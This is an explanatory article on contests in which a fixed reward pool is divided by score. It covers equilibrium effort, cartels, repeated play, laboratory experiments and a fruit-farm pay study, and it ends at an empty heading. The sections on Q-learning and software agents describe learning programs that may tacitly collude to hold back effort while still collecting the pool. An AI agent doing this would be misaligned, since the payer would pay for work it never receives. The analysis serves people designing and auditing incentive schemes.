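# Fixed reward pools shared by score, and collusion among learning agents

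## How a fixed pool divided by score works

A fixed reward pool is a sum of money set aside in advance and divided among several agents according to their scores. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Bitcoin miners compete for new coins in roughly this way, and musicians earn streaming royalties in a similar way. Economists study such arrangements as contests, in research that goes back to Gordon Tullock's 1967 and 1980 papers on the resources people spend seeking political favours.

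Suppose a payer has 100 units to divide between two agents. If the agents score 30 and 20, they receive 60 and 40. If they score 3 and 2, they still receive 60 and 40, for a tenth of the work. Either agent can raise its own pay by working harder, which lowers the other's pay by the same amount. Each agent therefore has a reason to work harder on its own, but together they have a reason to work less. Under a piece rate, a fixed payment per unit of output, each agent would still have a reason to work, but the joint reason to work less would disappear because neither agent's pay would depend on the other. The payer's total cost would also vary with output.

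The payer cares about contribution, meaning work of real value to it, but can pay only on a score, which is a measurement of that contribution. The basic model assumes the score equals the contribution. In practice, a score can be wrong, and an agent can inflate it.

### One round between rivals

Call the pool V, the number of agents n, the effort of agent i xᵢ, the total effort X, and the cost of a unit of effort c. Agent i's profit is

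uᵢ = V·xᵢ/X − c·xᵢ

where V·xᵢ/X is its payment and c·xᵢ is what the effort costs it. If nobody makes any effort, the usual convention splits the pool equally. A game with this payoff is a share contest. In a lottery contest one agent wins the whole pool, with a chance equal to its share of total effort. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, set the two side by side and show that agents who care only about average profit have the same equilibrium in both. That is convenient, because economists worked out much of the theory for lotteries.

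How hard will a self-interested agent work? Differentiating the profit with respect to xᵢ gives the gain from a little more effort, and the agent stops where that gain is zero:

V·(X − xᵢ)/X² = c

The left side is the payment per unit of effort, V/X, multiplied by the fraction of the pool that the other agents hold. An agent that already has most of the pool gains little from extra effort, since it would mostly be diluting its own earlier work. When all agents are alike, X = n·x, and the condition becomes

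x = V(n−1)/(n²c)

This is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Each agent collects V/n, spends V(n−1)/n² on effort and keeps V/n². Together the agents spend V(n−1)/n, so dissipation, the fraction of the pool's value spent on effort, is (n−1)/n, which is half for two agents and nine tenths for ten. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives a more general version in which the payer divides the pool by score raised to a power ε of at most one. Effort is then ε times as large, so a payer who divided by the square root of the score would get half the work. The equilibrium is unique, and Ghosh (2023) notes in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that it stays unique if each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

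With V = 100, c = 1 and two agents, each chooses an effort of 25, receives 50 and keeps 25. If both cut their effort to 1, each still receives 50 but keeps 49. Their joint profit is V − cX, so it rises as their total effort X falls. The cartel outcome, meaning the choices that maximise joint profit, is therefore for both to make almost no effort and still share the full pool.

This restraint is easy to exploit. In *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) give the most profitable reply to rivals whose efforts add up to S, which in the present notation is √(VS/c) − S, or zero if S exceeds V/c. Against a partner at 1, the best reply is 10 − 1 = 9. The cheat takes nine tenths of the pool and keeps 81 after costs, while its partner is left with 9. The partner's best reply to 9 is 21, the cheat's best reply to 21 is about 24.8, and the next reply rounds to 25. Ghosh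 and Goldberg prove that identical agents who keep replying this way converge quickly to the equilibrium, though agents with different costs may never converge.

When all of an agent's rivals make zero effort, the agent has no best reply, because any positive effort wins the whole pool and half that effort would win it too. Ghosh and Goldberg handle this case by assuming that the agent replies with some tiny fixed effort. Real scoring systems usually have a smallest unit, which also solves the problem.

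Costs also differ in real pools, and the agent with the lower cost puts in more effort. If two agents have costs of 1 and 2 per unit of effort, Corchón's formulas give them two thirds and one third of the pool, with profits of 44.4 and 11.1. With three agents, the one with the highest cost drops out unless that cost is below the other two combined, so an agent with a cost of 2 has no reason to compete against two rivals with costs of 1.

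### Crowding

So far we have assumed a number of agents without explaining it. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, criticized the early models for the same omission. In those models, total spending could be above or below the value of the prize, but there was no explanation of why that many contestants had entered.

If each agent has an entry cost F, which might be equipment, registration or what it could have earned elsewhere, agents keep entering as long as the rivalrous profit V/n² covers F. Entry therefore stops when n is about √(V/F). Corchón reaches the same formula by letting people choose between the contest and a productive job. With V = 100 and F = 1, ten agents enter. Each puts in an effort of 9, receives 10, and has nothing left after its entry cost. An eleventh agent would reduce everyone's profit before entry costs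 to 0.83, which is less than F.

With free entry, each agent's profit is zero whatever the pool V and entry cost F. Effort uses up all of the pool except V/n, and agents enter until their combined entry costs, nF, equal that remainder. If the payer makes the pool four times larger, twice as many agents enter and each still earns nothing.

Crowding is entry or extra effort that shrinks every other agent's share, and it gives the payer less extra work than the number of entrants suggests. In the example, two rivals supply 50 units of work, five supply 80 and ten supply 90. The tenth agent works 9 units, but the other nine cut their combined effort by almost 8, so the total rises by only 1.1. However, sharing by score can attract useful agents that a single big prize would deter. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, found more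 entry and more total achievement under proportional payment, because weaker contestants were less discouraged.

Free entry also makes collusion less profitable. Suppose the ten agents in the example agreed to do almost no work. Each would collect 10 for an entry cost of 1, and that profit would attract outsiders. If the newcomers also held back, entry would continue until V/n fell to F, which takes a hundred agents. Each would then pay 1 to collect 1, so the payer would have spent 100 on almost no work and the colluders would make no profit. Agents that want to profit from a slowdown need a way to keep others out as well as a way to enforce the agreement among themselves.

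### Repeated play and the threat of rivalry

In a single round, agents have no incentive to hold back. In repeated rounds they may have one, because an agent that breaks restraint now may earn less later. The standard threat is to hold back as long as everyone else has, and to return permanently to the rivalrous effort after any breach. This threat is credible because the rivalrous effort is the one-round equilibrium, so once all the others have returned to it, no agent can do better by choosing a different effort.

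Whether the threat is enough depends on the discount factor δ, the weight an agent places on the next round's profit relative to this round's. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Take n agents at almost zero effort. Each earns V/n per round, which is worth (V/n)/(1−δ) over an endless run of rounds. A cheat makes a token effort, takes nearly all of V once, and earns V/n² in every round afterwards. Restraint is worth keeping if

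(V/n)/(1−δ) ≥ V + δ(V/n²)/(1−δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ n/(n+1). Brookins and Jindapon (2024), in *Collusion in Large Contests*, derive this threshold for groups of any size. It is 2/3 for two agents, 0.8 for four and about 0.91 for ten. Read as a chance of continuing, the threshold means that the agents must expect at least n + 1 rounds. Larger groups need more patience because each member's slice of the quiet life is smaller while the prize for cheating stays at V.

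Neither V nor c appears in the condition, so a bigger pool neither helps nor hurts a cartel of this kind. The smallest unit of effort matters slightly. *Indefinitely Repeated Contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2018) restricts two players to whole-number spending for a prize of 120. A player who cheats must therefore spend at least 1, which lowers the threshold from 0.667 to 0.663.

Agents too impatient to keep effort near zero can still sustain a smaller reduction. In the two-agent example, an effort of 1 each earns 49, cheating earns 81 and rivalry earns 25, so the discount factor δ must be at least (81 − 49)/(81 − 25), or 0.57. An effort of 9 each earns 41 and cheating then earns at most 49, so a δ of one third is enough. Brookins and Jindapon show that for any discount factor above zero, the group can sustain some effort below the rivalrous level. A payer should therefore expect the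 extent of collusion to vary, with a modest slowdown much easier to keep up than a complete one.

A harsher punishment than a return to rivalry could work somewhat better for small groups. An agent can always sit idle and lose nothing, so no punishment can push its future profit below zero. If an agent that cheated could expect zero profit for ever after, the inequality above would become δ ≥ (n−1)/n. The minimum δ would fall from 0.67 to 0.5 for two agents, but only from 0.91 to 0.90 for ten.

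The agents also have to notice a breach. A share contest makes this easier because each agent can work out the total score from its own payment. An agent that made an effort of 1 and received 10 instead of 50 knows that the scores added up to 10, so its partner chose 9. An agent that loses a lottery contest learns far less. In a larger group, an agent can tell from its payment that somebody cheated but not who, which is why the threatened punishment in Brookins and Jindapon's model applies to everybody.

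In *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*, Boudreau and Shunda (2015) modify the plain share contest by adding a small amount α to every agent's effort when the prize is allocated. They interpret α as luck, but in a pool it could equally be a few points that the payer gives every participant. An agent that makes a token effort while the others are idle no longer captures the whole prize, because the idle agents also hold points. With two agents and V = 100, adding α = 1 lowers the threshold for zero effort from 0.67 to 0.57. A larger prize now makes collusion harder. With V = 100 and α = 0.9, adding agents first raises the threshold and later lowers it. The rule that bigger groups collude less easily therefore holds for the plain share contest, but a payer whose formula includes a participation bonus cannot rely on it.

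If agents know which round is last, they compete in it instead of holding back, because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have nothing to lose by competing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People in laboratory experiments follow this reasoning less consistently. The published experiment, *Indefinitely repeated contests*, found that players spent less when they expected more rounds, although the difference shrank as they gained experience.

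Collusion, strictly speaking, is joint restraint that agents maintain because breaking it would bring punishment. It doesn't require communication. Low effort alone doesn't prove collusion, since the reward may not justify the work, or the agents may not have learned that effort increases their reward.

### When only some of the agents collude

Everything above assumed that the whole group holds back. Suppose instead that k of the n agents make a side contract, an agreement to which the payer is not a party, and act as a single player. The arithmetic also covers one owner who runs k accounts. The contest now has n − k + 1 players, namely the cartel and each outsider, and each of them earns V/(n−k+1)². Before the agreement the k members together earned kV/n². They gain only if

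(n−k+1)² < n²/k

With ten agents, the smallest cartel that passes the test has eight members, since 9 is less than 12.5. A cartel of seven fails because 16 is more than 14.3. The minimum is four members in a group of five and 91 in a group of a hundred.

Smaller cartels fail because the outsiders respond by increasing their effort. When seven of the ten agents combine, their joint effort drops from 63 to about 19, and each of the three outsiders roughly doubles its effort, from 9 to about 19. The cartel members save on effort but lose so much of the pool that their combined profit falls from 7 to 6.25. A cartel of eight succeeds, but its members gain little. Each member's profit rises from 1 to 1.39, while each of the two outsiders sees its profit rise from 1 to 11.1. A member that left while the other seven stayed together would increase its profit to 6.25.

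Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, pointed out that in ordinary markets where firms choose quantities, some mergers likewise reduce the joint profit of the firms that merge. Huck, Konrad and Müller (2002), in *Merger and Collusion in Contests*, work out when cooperation in contests benefits those who cooperate, which depends on the curvature of the rule that converts effort into shares. The eight-in-ten figure applies to the plain proportional rule when outsiders respond in their own interest within the round. Outsiders who expect many further rounds might prefer to hold back too.

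The effect of a cartel on total work is fairly reassuring for a payer. Ten rivals supply 90 units of work. If eight of them form a cartel, the total is still about 67, because the two outsiders supply more and make up much of the shortfall.

### The pool as a market

Economists had a theory of this game long before anyone called it a contest. In a Cournot market, named after the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm decides how much to produce and the total determines the price. The equivalence takes two lines:

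If firm i produces xᵢ units at a cost of c each and the market price is p = V/X, the firm's profit is p·xᵢ − c·xᵢ = V·xᵢ/X − c·xᵢ, which is uᵢ.

If buyers spend V in total however much they get, the price per unit is V/X, where X is the total amount they buy. This fairly describes a payer with a fixed pool. The observation comes from Koji Okuguchi's 1995 work and from Szidarovszky and Okuguchi's *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure Nash Equilibrium in Rent-Seeking Games* (1997), where it helps prove that an equilibrium exists.

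The market's price is the pool's payment per unit of effort. At the rivalrous equilibrium it equals cn/(n−1), so it falls towards cost as agents arrive. For V = 100 and c = 1, and before any entry costs, the cases above look like this:

| Situation | Total effort | Payment per unit of effort | Profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 50 | 2.00 | 25 |
| Two agents at an effort of 1 each | 2 | 50.00 | 49 |
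| Ten rivals | 90 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Ten agents, eight of them in a cartel | 66.7 | 1.50 | 1.39 inside, 11.1 outside |

A joint slowdown in a pool is thus equivalent to a supracompetitive price, meaning a price above the one-round Nash equilibrium. Research on algorithms that set prices or quantities is therefore relevant to reward pools. Learning to restrict output in a Cournot market with this demand curve is the same as learning to slack in a share contest.

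The translation is exact only for firms that choose quantities, but in many studies of pricing algorithms, firms choose prices. Menezes and Quiggin (2009), in *Markets for Influence*, show how much this difference can matter. They treat contestants as buyers of influence, like candidates paying for votes, and change only what the contestants choose. Two contestants together spend half the value of the prize if each chooses how much to spend, a third if each chooses how much influence to buy, and all of it if each names a price per vote.

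Agents in a share contest also respond to rivals differently from firms that compete on price. A firm that sees a rival raise its price usually wants to raise its own, so one firm's restraint encourages restraint in others. In a share contest, an agent's best reply rises with its rivals' total effort until that total reaches V/(4c), which is 25 in the running example, and then falls. Near the cartel outcome, an agent therefore responds to a cut in its partner's effort by cutting its own, though it still exerts far more effort than its partner. In a crowded pool, it responds to cuts by its rivals by increasing its effort, which is why the partial cartels fail.

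A fixed pool also differs from an ordinary market in its demand. Most buyers stop buying when the price gets high enough, so a monopolist still produces a fair amount. The payer of a fixed pool has promised to pay V however little is produced, so a cartel's ideal output is close to zero. This makes both full collusion and cheating on it more lucrative than in an ordinary market. Finally, the payer may get an inflated score, a problem that a customer buying a tonne of steel doesn't have.

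### Waste or useful work

The model does not specify whether effort benefits anyone. Tullock had in mind rent-seeking, which is spending to win a privilege, such as a monopoly licence or a tariff, that somebody would get anyway. If two lobbyists spend a total of 50 units competing for a licence worth 100, society loses 50 units of time and talent. If they tacitly agree to spend 1 each, society loses only 2, so their collusion reduces the waste. The rent-seeking literature treats dissipation as a measure of harm, and Corchón remarks that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop many such contests. The same planner might subsidise a contest for research and development, where effort produces something of value.

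A payer who wants the work loses when the agents hold back. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 3 to the payer and costs an agent 1. If two rivals deliver 50 units between them for a pool of 100, the payer receives work worth 150 and is 50 ahead. If they hold back to 1 unit each, the payer receives work worth 6 in total for the same 100 and is 94 behind. The payer is 144 worse off, while the agents gain 24 each, or 48 together. The remaining 96 is value that nobody receives.

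Most real pools fall between these extremes. A payer may value the first 50 units of work highly and the next 40 hardly at all, so some crowding is wasteful even though the work is genuine. If agents can also spend effort on raising their scores without contributing anything, that part of their effort is rent-seeking, and reducing it would not harm the payer.

### Q-learning and self-play

The agents so far have known the payoff formula and reasoned their way to a best reply. Learning programs usually start without that knowledge and find out by trial and error what pays. Q-learning is one of the simplest methods and the workhorse of research on algorithmic collusion. The program keeps a table with one entry for each action in each situation it can recognise. The entry is its running estimate of the profit it will collect, now and later, if it takes that action and acts as well as it can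 from then on. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest entry. Now and then it tries another at random, because otherwise it would never discover that its table was wrong. After every round it adjusts the entry for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, determines how far one round can shift an estimate. The discount factor δ has the same role as in the theory of repeated play.

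In the two-agent example with δ = 0.9, a program's situation is the pair of efforts from the previous round. Both agents chose 1 last time, and the program's partner will go back to 25 for good after any breach. Holding back for ever is worth 49/(1 − 0.9) = 490. Cheating once with an effort of 9 is worth 81 now and 25 a round afterwards, or 81 + 0.9 × 250 = 306. If the program's table wrongly values cheating at 400 but correctly values rivalry at 250, one experience of cheating with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the cheating entry to 390.6, and repeated experiences bring it down towards 306. A program with accurate entries would hold back, even though the update rule has no term for a cartel or a rival. With δ = 0.5, holding back is worth 98 and cheating 106, so the program would cheat.

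The partner in this example already punished cheating. In self-play, an agent's rivals are copies of it or learn alongside it, and none of them starts with a useful policy. In an unchanging environment, a Q-learner's estimates become correct if it tries every action often enough and shrinks its learning rate suitably. Among other learners, the environment keeps changing because their policies change. An estimated profit of 81 from cheating may be accurate while the partner has not yet learned to punish, but wrong a thousand rounds later. The agents' final behavior can therefore depend on their learning rates, how long they experiment, and luck.

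A program whose table has a single situation, with no record of the previous round, cannot make its effort depend on what anyone did, so it cannot carry out a threat. Two such programs might still drift into low effort and stay there for a long time. They would not be colluding, although the payer would lose as much as it would to a cartel.

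## Laboratory contests in which people share a prize

Economists have run share contests in laboratories, usually with students who play for real money. In most of these experiments, effort means spending points. A player starts each round with some points, spends part of them on contest tokens, which produce nothing of value, and keeps the rest.

### Sixty rounds in groups of three

Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information Feedback and Contest Structure in Rent-Seeking Games*, put 123 students into groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. Each student received 1,000 points per round, and each group competed for a prize of 1,000 points. Some groups played a share contest and others a lottery contest. Equilibrium spending is the same in both, at about 222 points per player or 667 per group. After each round, the experimenters showed some students only their own earnings,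 and showed others what both rivals had spent and earned as well.

Over the last 30 rounds, the groups behaved as follows:

| Contest and feedback | Average group spending | Compared with equilibrium | Rounds in which the group spent more than the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, own earnings only | 657 | 2% below | 6% |
| Share, full feedback | 794 | 19% above | 23% |
| Lottery, full feedback | 752 | 13% above | 26% |
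| Lottery, own earnings only | 1,110 | 67% above | 59% |

Spending started high in all four conditions. In share contests with own feedback, average spending was 842 in the first 30 rounds, then fell to almost exactly the equilibrium. Individual groups did not settle at the equilibrium, however, and over the whole session the highest and lowest spenders in a group were typically 363 points apart.

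Extra information raised spending in share contests and lowered it in lotteries. Players in a share contest could already work out their best reply from their own payment, but lottery players who saw only their own earnings could not. Over the last 30 rounds, 70% of those lottery players earned less than they would have by spending nothing.

In a follow-up lottery, Fallucchi and colleagues let players choose between tokens that rivals could see and hidden tokens at the same price. Players mostly chose hidden tokens, although they would have gained as a group from openness. Visible tokens made up 32% of spending in the first half and 13% in the second, and average spending stayed as high as when the experimenters had withheld the information.

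### Copying the best earner

Why would seeing the rivals' results make people in a share contest spend more? Fallucchi and colleagues' answer is that some of them copy whoever earned the most. When each unit of effort costs 1, an agent's profit is

uᵢ = xᵢ·(V/X − 1)

The bracket is the same for everyone in the round. When total spending X is below the prize V, the bracket is positive, so the biggest spender earns the most.

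Suppose all three players begin by spending the equilibrium amount of 222 each, and each keeps 111. One player then raises its spending to 300, which brings the total to 744. That player keeps 103, 8 less than before, but the other two keep only 76 each. Anyone looking for that round's best earner will pick the player who spent 300, even though the increase was a mistake. If the other two copy it, the group spends 900 and each player keeps 33. If one player then spends 333, it is ahead again, keeping about 24 while the others keep about 22 each.

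This continues until the group's total spending reaches 1,000 and nobody makes a profit. Beyond that point every token loses money, so the smallest spender does best and copying brings spending back down. Imitation therefore leads to full dissipation in a share contest, provided that players occasionally try new amounts. Otherwise, the group would settle on whatever the best earner spent in the first round. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved the corresponding result for Cournot markets in 1997.

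With full feedback, the students spent 79% of the prize, between the 67% expected in equilibrium and the 100% expected under pure imitation. Fallucchi and colleagues estimated that, other things equal, a player with full feedback closed about 27% of the gap to the best earner's spending and 19% of the gap to their own best reply from one round to the next. Players who saw only their own earnings had nobody to copy, and closed 45% of the gap to their best reply. In lotteries, the best earner is the winner, who may have been lucky, and players gave more weight to the best reply than to copying.

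### Fixed groups and changing groups

If the three players in a group had agreed to spend almost nothing, each would have kept about 333 points a round, three times the equilibrium profit. Average profits in all four conditions were far below this.

Fallucchi and Renner (2016), in *Reputational Concerns in Repeated Rent Seeking Contests*, tested whether meeting the same rivals repeatedly helps people restrain their spending. They compared fixed groups of three with groups reshuffled every round, using lottery contests that again had 60 rounds and a prize of 1,000. With full feedback, the fixed groups spent 834 on average and the changing groups 878, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With own feedback only, the fixed groups spent more, at 1,131 against 915. Fallucchi and Renner found no successful collusion in any condition. The averages for the fixed groups are almost identical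 to those of the 2013 lotteries, so the new evidence comes from the changing groups.

The extra spending in fixed groups looks like a contest for status. When players saw only their own feedback, three losses in a row led those in fixed groups to raise their spending by 66 points on average, compared with 35 in changing groups. Fallucchi and Renner suggest that people care about how often they win relative to particular rivals, which they can track only if the rivals stay the same. Their evidence is indirect, but the obvious alternative, that players took the losses as a sign of heavy spending by rivals, does not explain the increase well. At this level of spending, the best reply to rivals who spend more is to spend less.

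Players in these experiments knew that round 60 was the last, which in theory rules out collusion. Brookins and colleagues removed the known ending in their experiments on indefinitely repeated contests. Pairs spent less when the ending was uncertain than when it was fixed at the same expected length, as theory predicts. Players also cooperated less in share contests than in lotteries, but only in the longer treatments. This is a little surprising, because a share contest normally makes it easier to notice when a rival stops cooperating. In the 2018 design, however, players saw their rival's spending in both formats, so the share contest did not have that advantage.

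### Twelve hundred rounds

Sixty rounds may be too few. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), 72 students played 1,200 four-second rounds in pairs or groups of three, with new partners after every 400 rounds. Their Cournot market is equivalent to a share contest with a pool of 120 and a cost of 10 per unit of effort. The players did not know the payoff formula and saw only what everyone in their group had chosen and earned in the previous round. A learning program placed in an unfamiliar pool would be in roughly the same position.

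| Effort per player | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Full dissipation | 6 | 4 |
| Equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Median, rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Median, rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Median, rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| Lowest effort allowed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first 50 rounds, the players copied the best earner and competed away most of the pool, much as in the shorter experiments. Effort then fell below the equilibrium without settling there, and by the last block the pairs were close to the cartel outcome. Groups of three also ended below the equilibrium, but by much less, and they differed a lot from one another.

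According to Friedman and colleagues, the players reached this outcome after they stopped copying the best earner and combined two habits that were simpler than working out best replies. They moved towards whatever the others had chosen. They also kept changing effort in the same direction if the last change had raised profit, and reversed if it had lowered it. If both members of a pair cut their effort from 3 to 2, for example, each still receives 60 but spends 20 instead of 30, so both see a higher profit and cut again. If one of them later jumps back up, the other soon follows, and the gain from cheating disappears.

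I would be fair to call this collusion in the strict sense.

In paid questions after the experiment, most players recognised that a player could gain by breaking away from the cartel outcome in a single round. Rivals quickly matched such moves, and players showed less restraint as the announced end approached.

Group size matters a great deal. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment on the first study, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the 1,200 rounds with six pairs and six groups of four. Three of the pairs settled at the cartel outcome and the other three near the equilibrium. None of the groups of four colluded permanently, and their median output stayed above the equilibrium throughout. The experiment used an ordinary market with linear demand, where cheating on a cartel is less tempting than in a share contest. Four agents sharing a fixed pool would therefore probably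 find restraint at least as difficult, although six groups is a small sample.

### Weak entrants, strong entrants and total effort

In these experiments everyone was equally able and nobody could leave. The 2010 entry experiment by Cason and colleagues instead gave people of differing ability a real task and let them choose whether to compete. Sharing the prize encouraged weaker people, and stronger people performed just as well as when a single winner took everything.

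The 2020 experiment by Cason and colleagues was less favourable to sharing. They randomly paired 144 students in each round and had everyone play three kinds of contest for a prize of 100. In one the best performer took the prize, another was a lottery, and in the third the players shared the prize. Performance depended on both effort and luck. With the smaller amount of luck, average effort was 62.4 when the best performer won, 51.3 in the lottery and 45.2 when players shared. Average profits rose in the same order, from 6.7 to 19.7 to 27.1.

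The choice between a single prize for the best performer and a shared pool therefore depends on whether a single prize would keep some agents from entering. If the agents are evenly matched and certain to take part, a single prize gets more work out of them for the same money. If they differ widely in ability, a single prize may attract only a few strong entrants, who face little competition.

### Why people spend too much

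Even when sharing the prize, the students in the 2020 experiment put in 31% more effort than the equilibrium of 34.6. Experience may explain much of the difference between this result and the near-equilibrium results in the Nottingham share contests. Cason and colleagues ran 20 rounds of each contest and showed players their rival's effort. In the first 20 rounds of the Nottingham share contests with full feedback, spending was 36% above equilibrium.

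Experience doesn't explain why people start so high. One popular explanation is that they enjoy winning. To measure this, Cason and colleagues asked their students to compete for a prize worth nothing, and nearly 60% put in some effort. Those who put in the most also worked harder in the other contests. In share contests, though, each extra unit of effort for the worthless prize was associated with only 0.07 more units in the real contest. The average student put in roughly 18 units for the worthless prize, which at that rate would account for little more than 1 of the 10.6 units of excess effort. The true effect could be larger, because a single round is a crude measure of someone's wish to win.

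Risk aversion doesn't help explain this, because the more cautious students put in less effort. Fallucchi and colleagues suggest a simpler possible explanation, that people's first choices depend on the range they can choose from. Their players could spend up to 1,000 and the equilibrium was 222, so careless choices were mostly too high. In an earlier lottery experiment by Robert Shupp, players could buy up to 40 tickets and the equilibrium was 27, but they bought about 18 on average, close to the middle of the range.

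### Applying the results to software agents

The percentages by which students overspend are a poor guide to how software will behave. A program that maximises its payment is not driven by a desire to win for its own sake or to get even with a rival, unless its training has produced something similar. The absence of collusion over 60 rounds is also weak evidence that programs will not collude, because a program can play thousands of rounds in minutes and keep a complete record of them, and pairs of people given 1,200 rounds did learn to hold back.

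The arithmetic of imitation still applies to learning agents, because it does not depend on motives. A developer who repeatedly keeps the highest-earning agents in a pool and replaces the others with copies of them applies the same rule as the students. If the developer compares agents within the same pool, this selection would favour agents that work harder than would maximise their own profit. If the developer instead compared whole groups by their joint profit, selection would favour groups that limit their effort.

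The range of permitted effort could matter for programs too. A program that begins by choosing at random will average near the middle of its range, whatever the equilibrium is. High effort in the early rounds may therefore reflect only a high upper limit, so a payer would need to see how effort changes with experience before concluding that the agents were competing.

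## Fruit pickers paid relative to one another

Unlike the students in those contests, who were strangers spending tokens, people who share a pool at work usually know each other. One British fruit farm paid the same workers from a shared pool for one half of a summer season and by piece rate for the other. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) compared the two halves and found that the average worker picked at least 50% more fruit per hour under piece rates.

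### How the farm set pay

The farm paid by the kilo throughout the 2002 season, but in the first half the rate depended on how fast everyone picked. *Relative and Absolute Incentives* (2004), an earlier paper by the same economists, gives the rate per kilo as

β = (w + c)/ȳ

where w is the hourly minimum wage, c is a constant that managers set at the start of the season, and ȳ is the average number of kilos per hour picked by everyone in that field that day. A supervisor announced a rate in the morning and could revise it in the evening, so that the average picker earned w + c per hour. A worker who picked yᵢ kilos per hour for h hours received

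h(w + c)·yᵢ/ȳ

If N people work the same hours and together pick Y kilos per hour, then ȳ = Y/N and person i is paid V·yᵢ/Y, where V = N·h·(w + c). This is the payment rule of a share contest in which the pool, V, is the crew's wages for the day.

Suppose 40 people each pick 5 kilos an hour and the target is £5 an hour, so the rate is £1 per kilo. If one of them speeds up to 6 kilos, the rate falls to 99.5p. The fast picker now earns £5.97 an hour and the other 39 lose about 2.5p each, which adds up to the 97p the fast picker gained. If all 40 speed up to 8 kilos, the rate falls to 62.5p and everyone still earns £5.

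The pool here is fixed per picker, which is the main departure from the exact model. Each extra picker adds another h(w + c), so a newcomer of average speed doesn't reduce the others' pay and there is no crowding. The farm also lost money in a different way from the payer in the model. It needed its fruit picked regardless, so it made up for the slowdown by putting more people in the fields, which raised its wage bill instead of cutting its output.

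The farm also topped up anyone whose pay fell below the minimum wage, and warned that it would dismiss workers who needed this repeatedly. Less than 1% of records included a top-up. The threat of dismissal gave slow individuals a reason to keep up with the crew, but it did not discourage the whole crew from slowing down together, because the rate per kilo would then rise to compensate.

### Before and after the switch

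The pickers were students aged 19 to 25 from Eastern and Central Europe. They lived on the farm, and their permits did not allow them to work elsewhere in Britain. Managers liked relative pay because it cancelled out the effects of bad weather and poor fields, which slow everybody down. Managers dropped it because they thought people were picking too slowly, and they announced the switch to piece rates on the day it took effect. From then on, the supervisor still set a rate each morning according to expected conditions, but could not revise it afterwards.

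Bandiera and colleagues followed 142 workers picking one type of fruit on 22 fields for 108 days, 54 under each pay scheme. They included only workers who had picked on at least ten field-days under each scheme, where a field-day is one field on one day. Barcodes recorded how much each person picked, which gave 10,215 daily records.

Average productivity rose 59%, from 5.01 to 7.98 kilos per hour, while hours stayed at just over eight a day. The rate per kilo fell, so better pay per kilo can't explain the extra work. The typical picker was worse off, picking over 50% more fruit while average daily earnings barely changed, although the top third earned more. The farm's labour cost per kilo fell by roughly 37%.

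The weak point of the design is that every field switched on the same day. Anything else that made picking easier from midsummer onwards could pass for an effect of the pay scheme. Much of the 2004 paper is therefore about ruling out such explanations:

- **Season and experience.** After adjusting for each worker's and field's usual productivity, the worker's experience, the stage of the field's picking life and any steady trend over the season, the estimated increase was 58%. Weather and the identity of the supervisors made no real difference.
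- **Crop and location.** The increase was about as large in the two biggest fields alone, which were next to each other and grew the same variety.
- **Natural jumps.** The two main fields were a quarter of the way through their picking lives at the switch, and the average worker had been picking for 19 days. Fields that used only one scheme showed no jump at the same stage, and neither did workers who arrived after the switch.
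- **Timing.** Managers might have switched during an unusually bad spell. Leaving out the last ten days of relative pay made the estimated increase larger, which is the opposite of what a bad spell would produce.
- **Quality.** Pickers had to sort fruit into two grades, and they did not sort it less accurately when they picked faster.

These checks make a seasonal explanation hard to sustain, though they cannot replace a group of fields left on the old scheme.

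Fear of a future rate cut, a motive unrelated to colleagues' pay, does not appear to explain why the pickers held back. In a 1952 study, Donald Roy described industrial workers who set informal quotas because they feared that management would respond to high output by cutting the rate. Pickers about to leave had little reason to fear this, but Bandiera and colleagues found that they were no faster in their last week than before.

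### Neither selfish nor fully cooperative

A selfish worker in a field of 40 would have little reason to show this much restraint, because picking more barely reduces the pay for fruit that worker has already picked. In the example above, an extra kilo earned the fast picker 97p, compared with £1 under a piece rate.

To compare selfishness with cooperation, Bandiera and colleagues give each worker a weight π on every co-worker's benefit from pay. A selfish worker has π = 0, and a worker who cares as much about each colleague's benefit as about their own has π = 1. They also assume that the cost of effort rises with its square, since picking gets harder the faster one goes. If all workers are alike and earn the same under both schemes, the equations reduce to

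output under relative pay / output under piece rates = √((1 − π)(1 − 1/N))

With N = 40, this gives:

| Weight on each co-worker's benefit | Output under relative pay, as a share of output under piece rates |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 99% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 62% |
| 1 (joint benefit) | 0% |

The actual figure was 63%. Selfish workers would have picked almost as much as under piece rates, while identical workers maximising their joint benefit would have picked nothing. The simple formula implies that the pickers gave other people's benefit about 0.6 times the weight they gave their own. Bandiera and colleagues allow for differences in ability and conclude that the average worker's weight was about 0.5.

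An intermediate result fits the theory of repeated play, in which a modest slowdown is easier to sustain than a complete one. There was also a practical limit on the slowdown, since managers would presumably have noticed if nobody picked any fruit.

The weight π measures how much the pickers held back, whatever their reason. A picker who held back out of kindness could have the same π as one who feared angry colleagues.

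### Friends, and bushes too tall to see over

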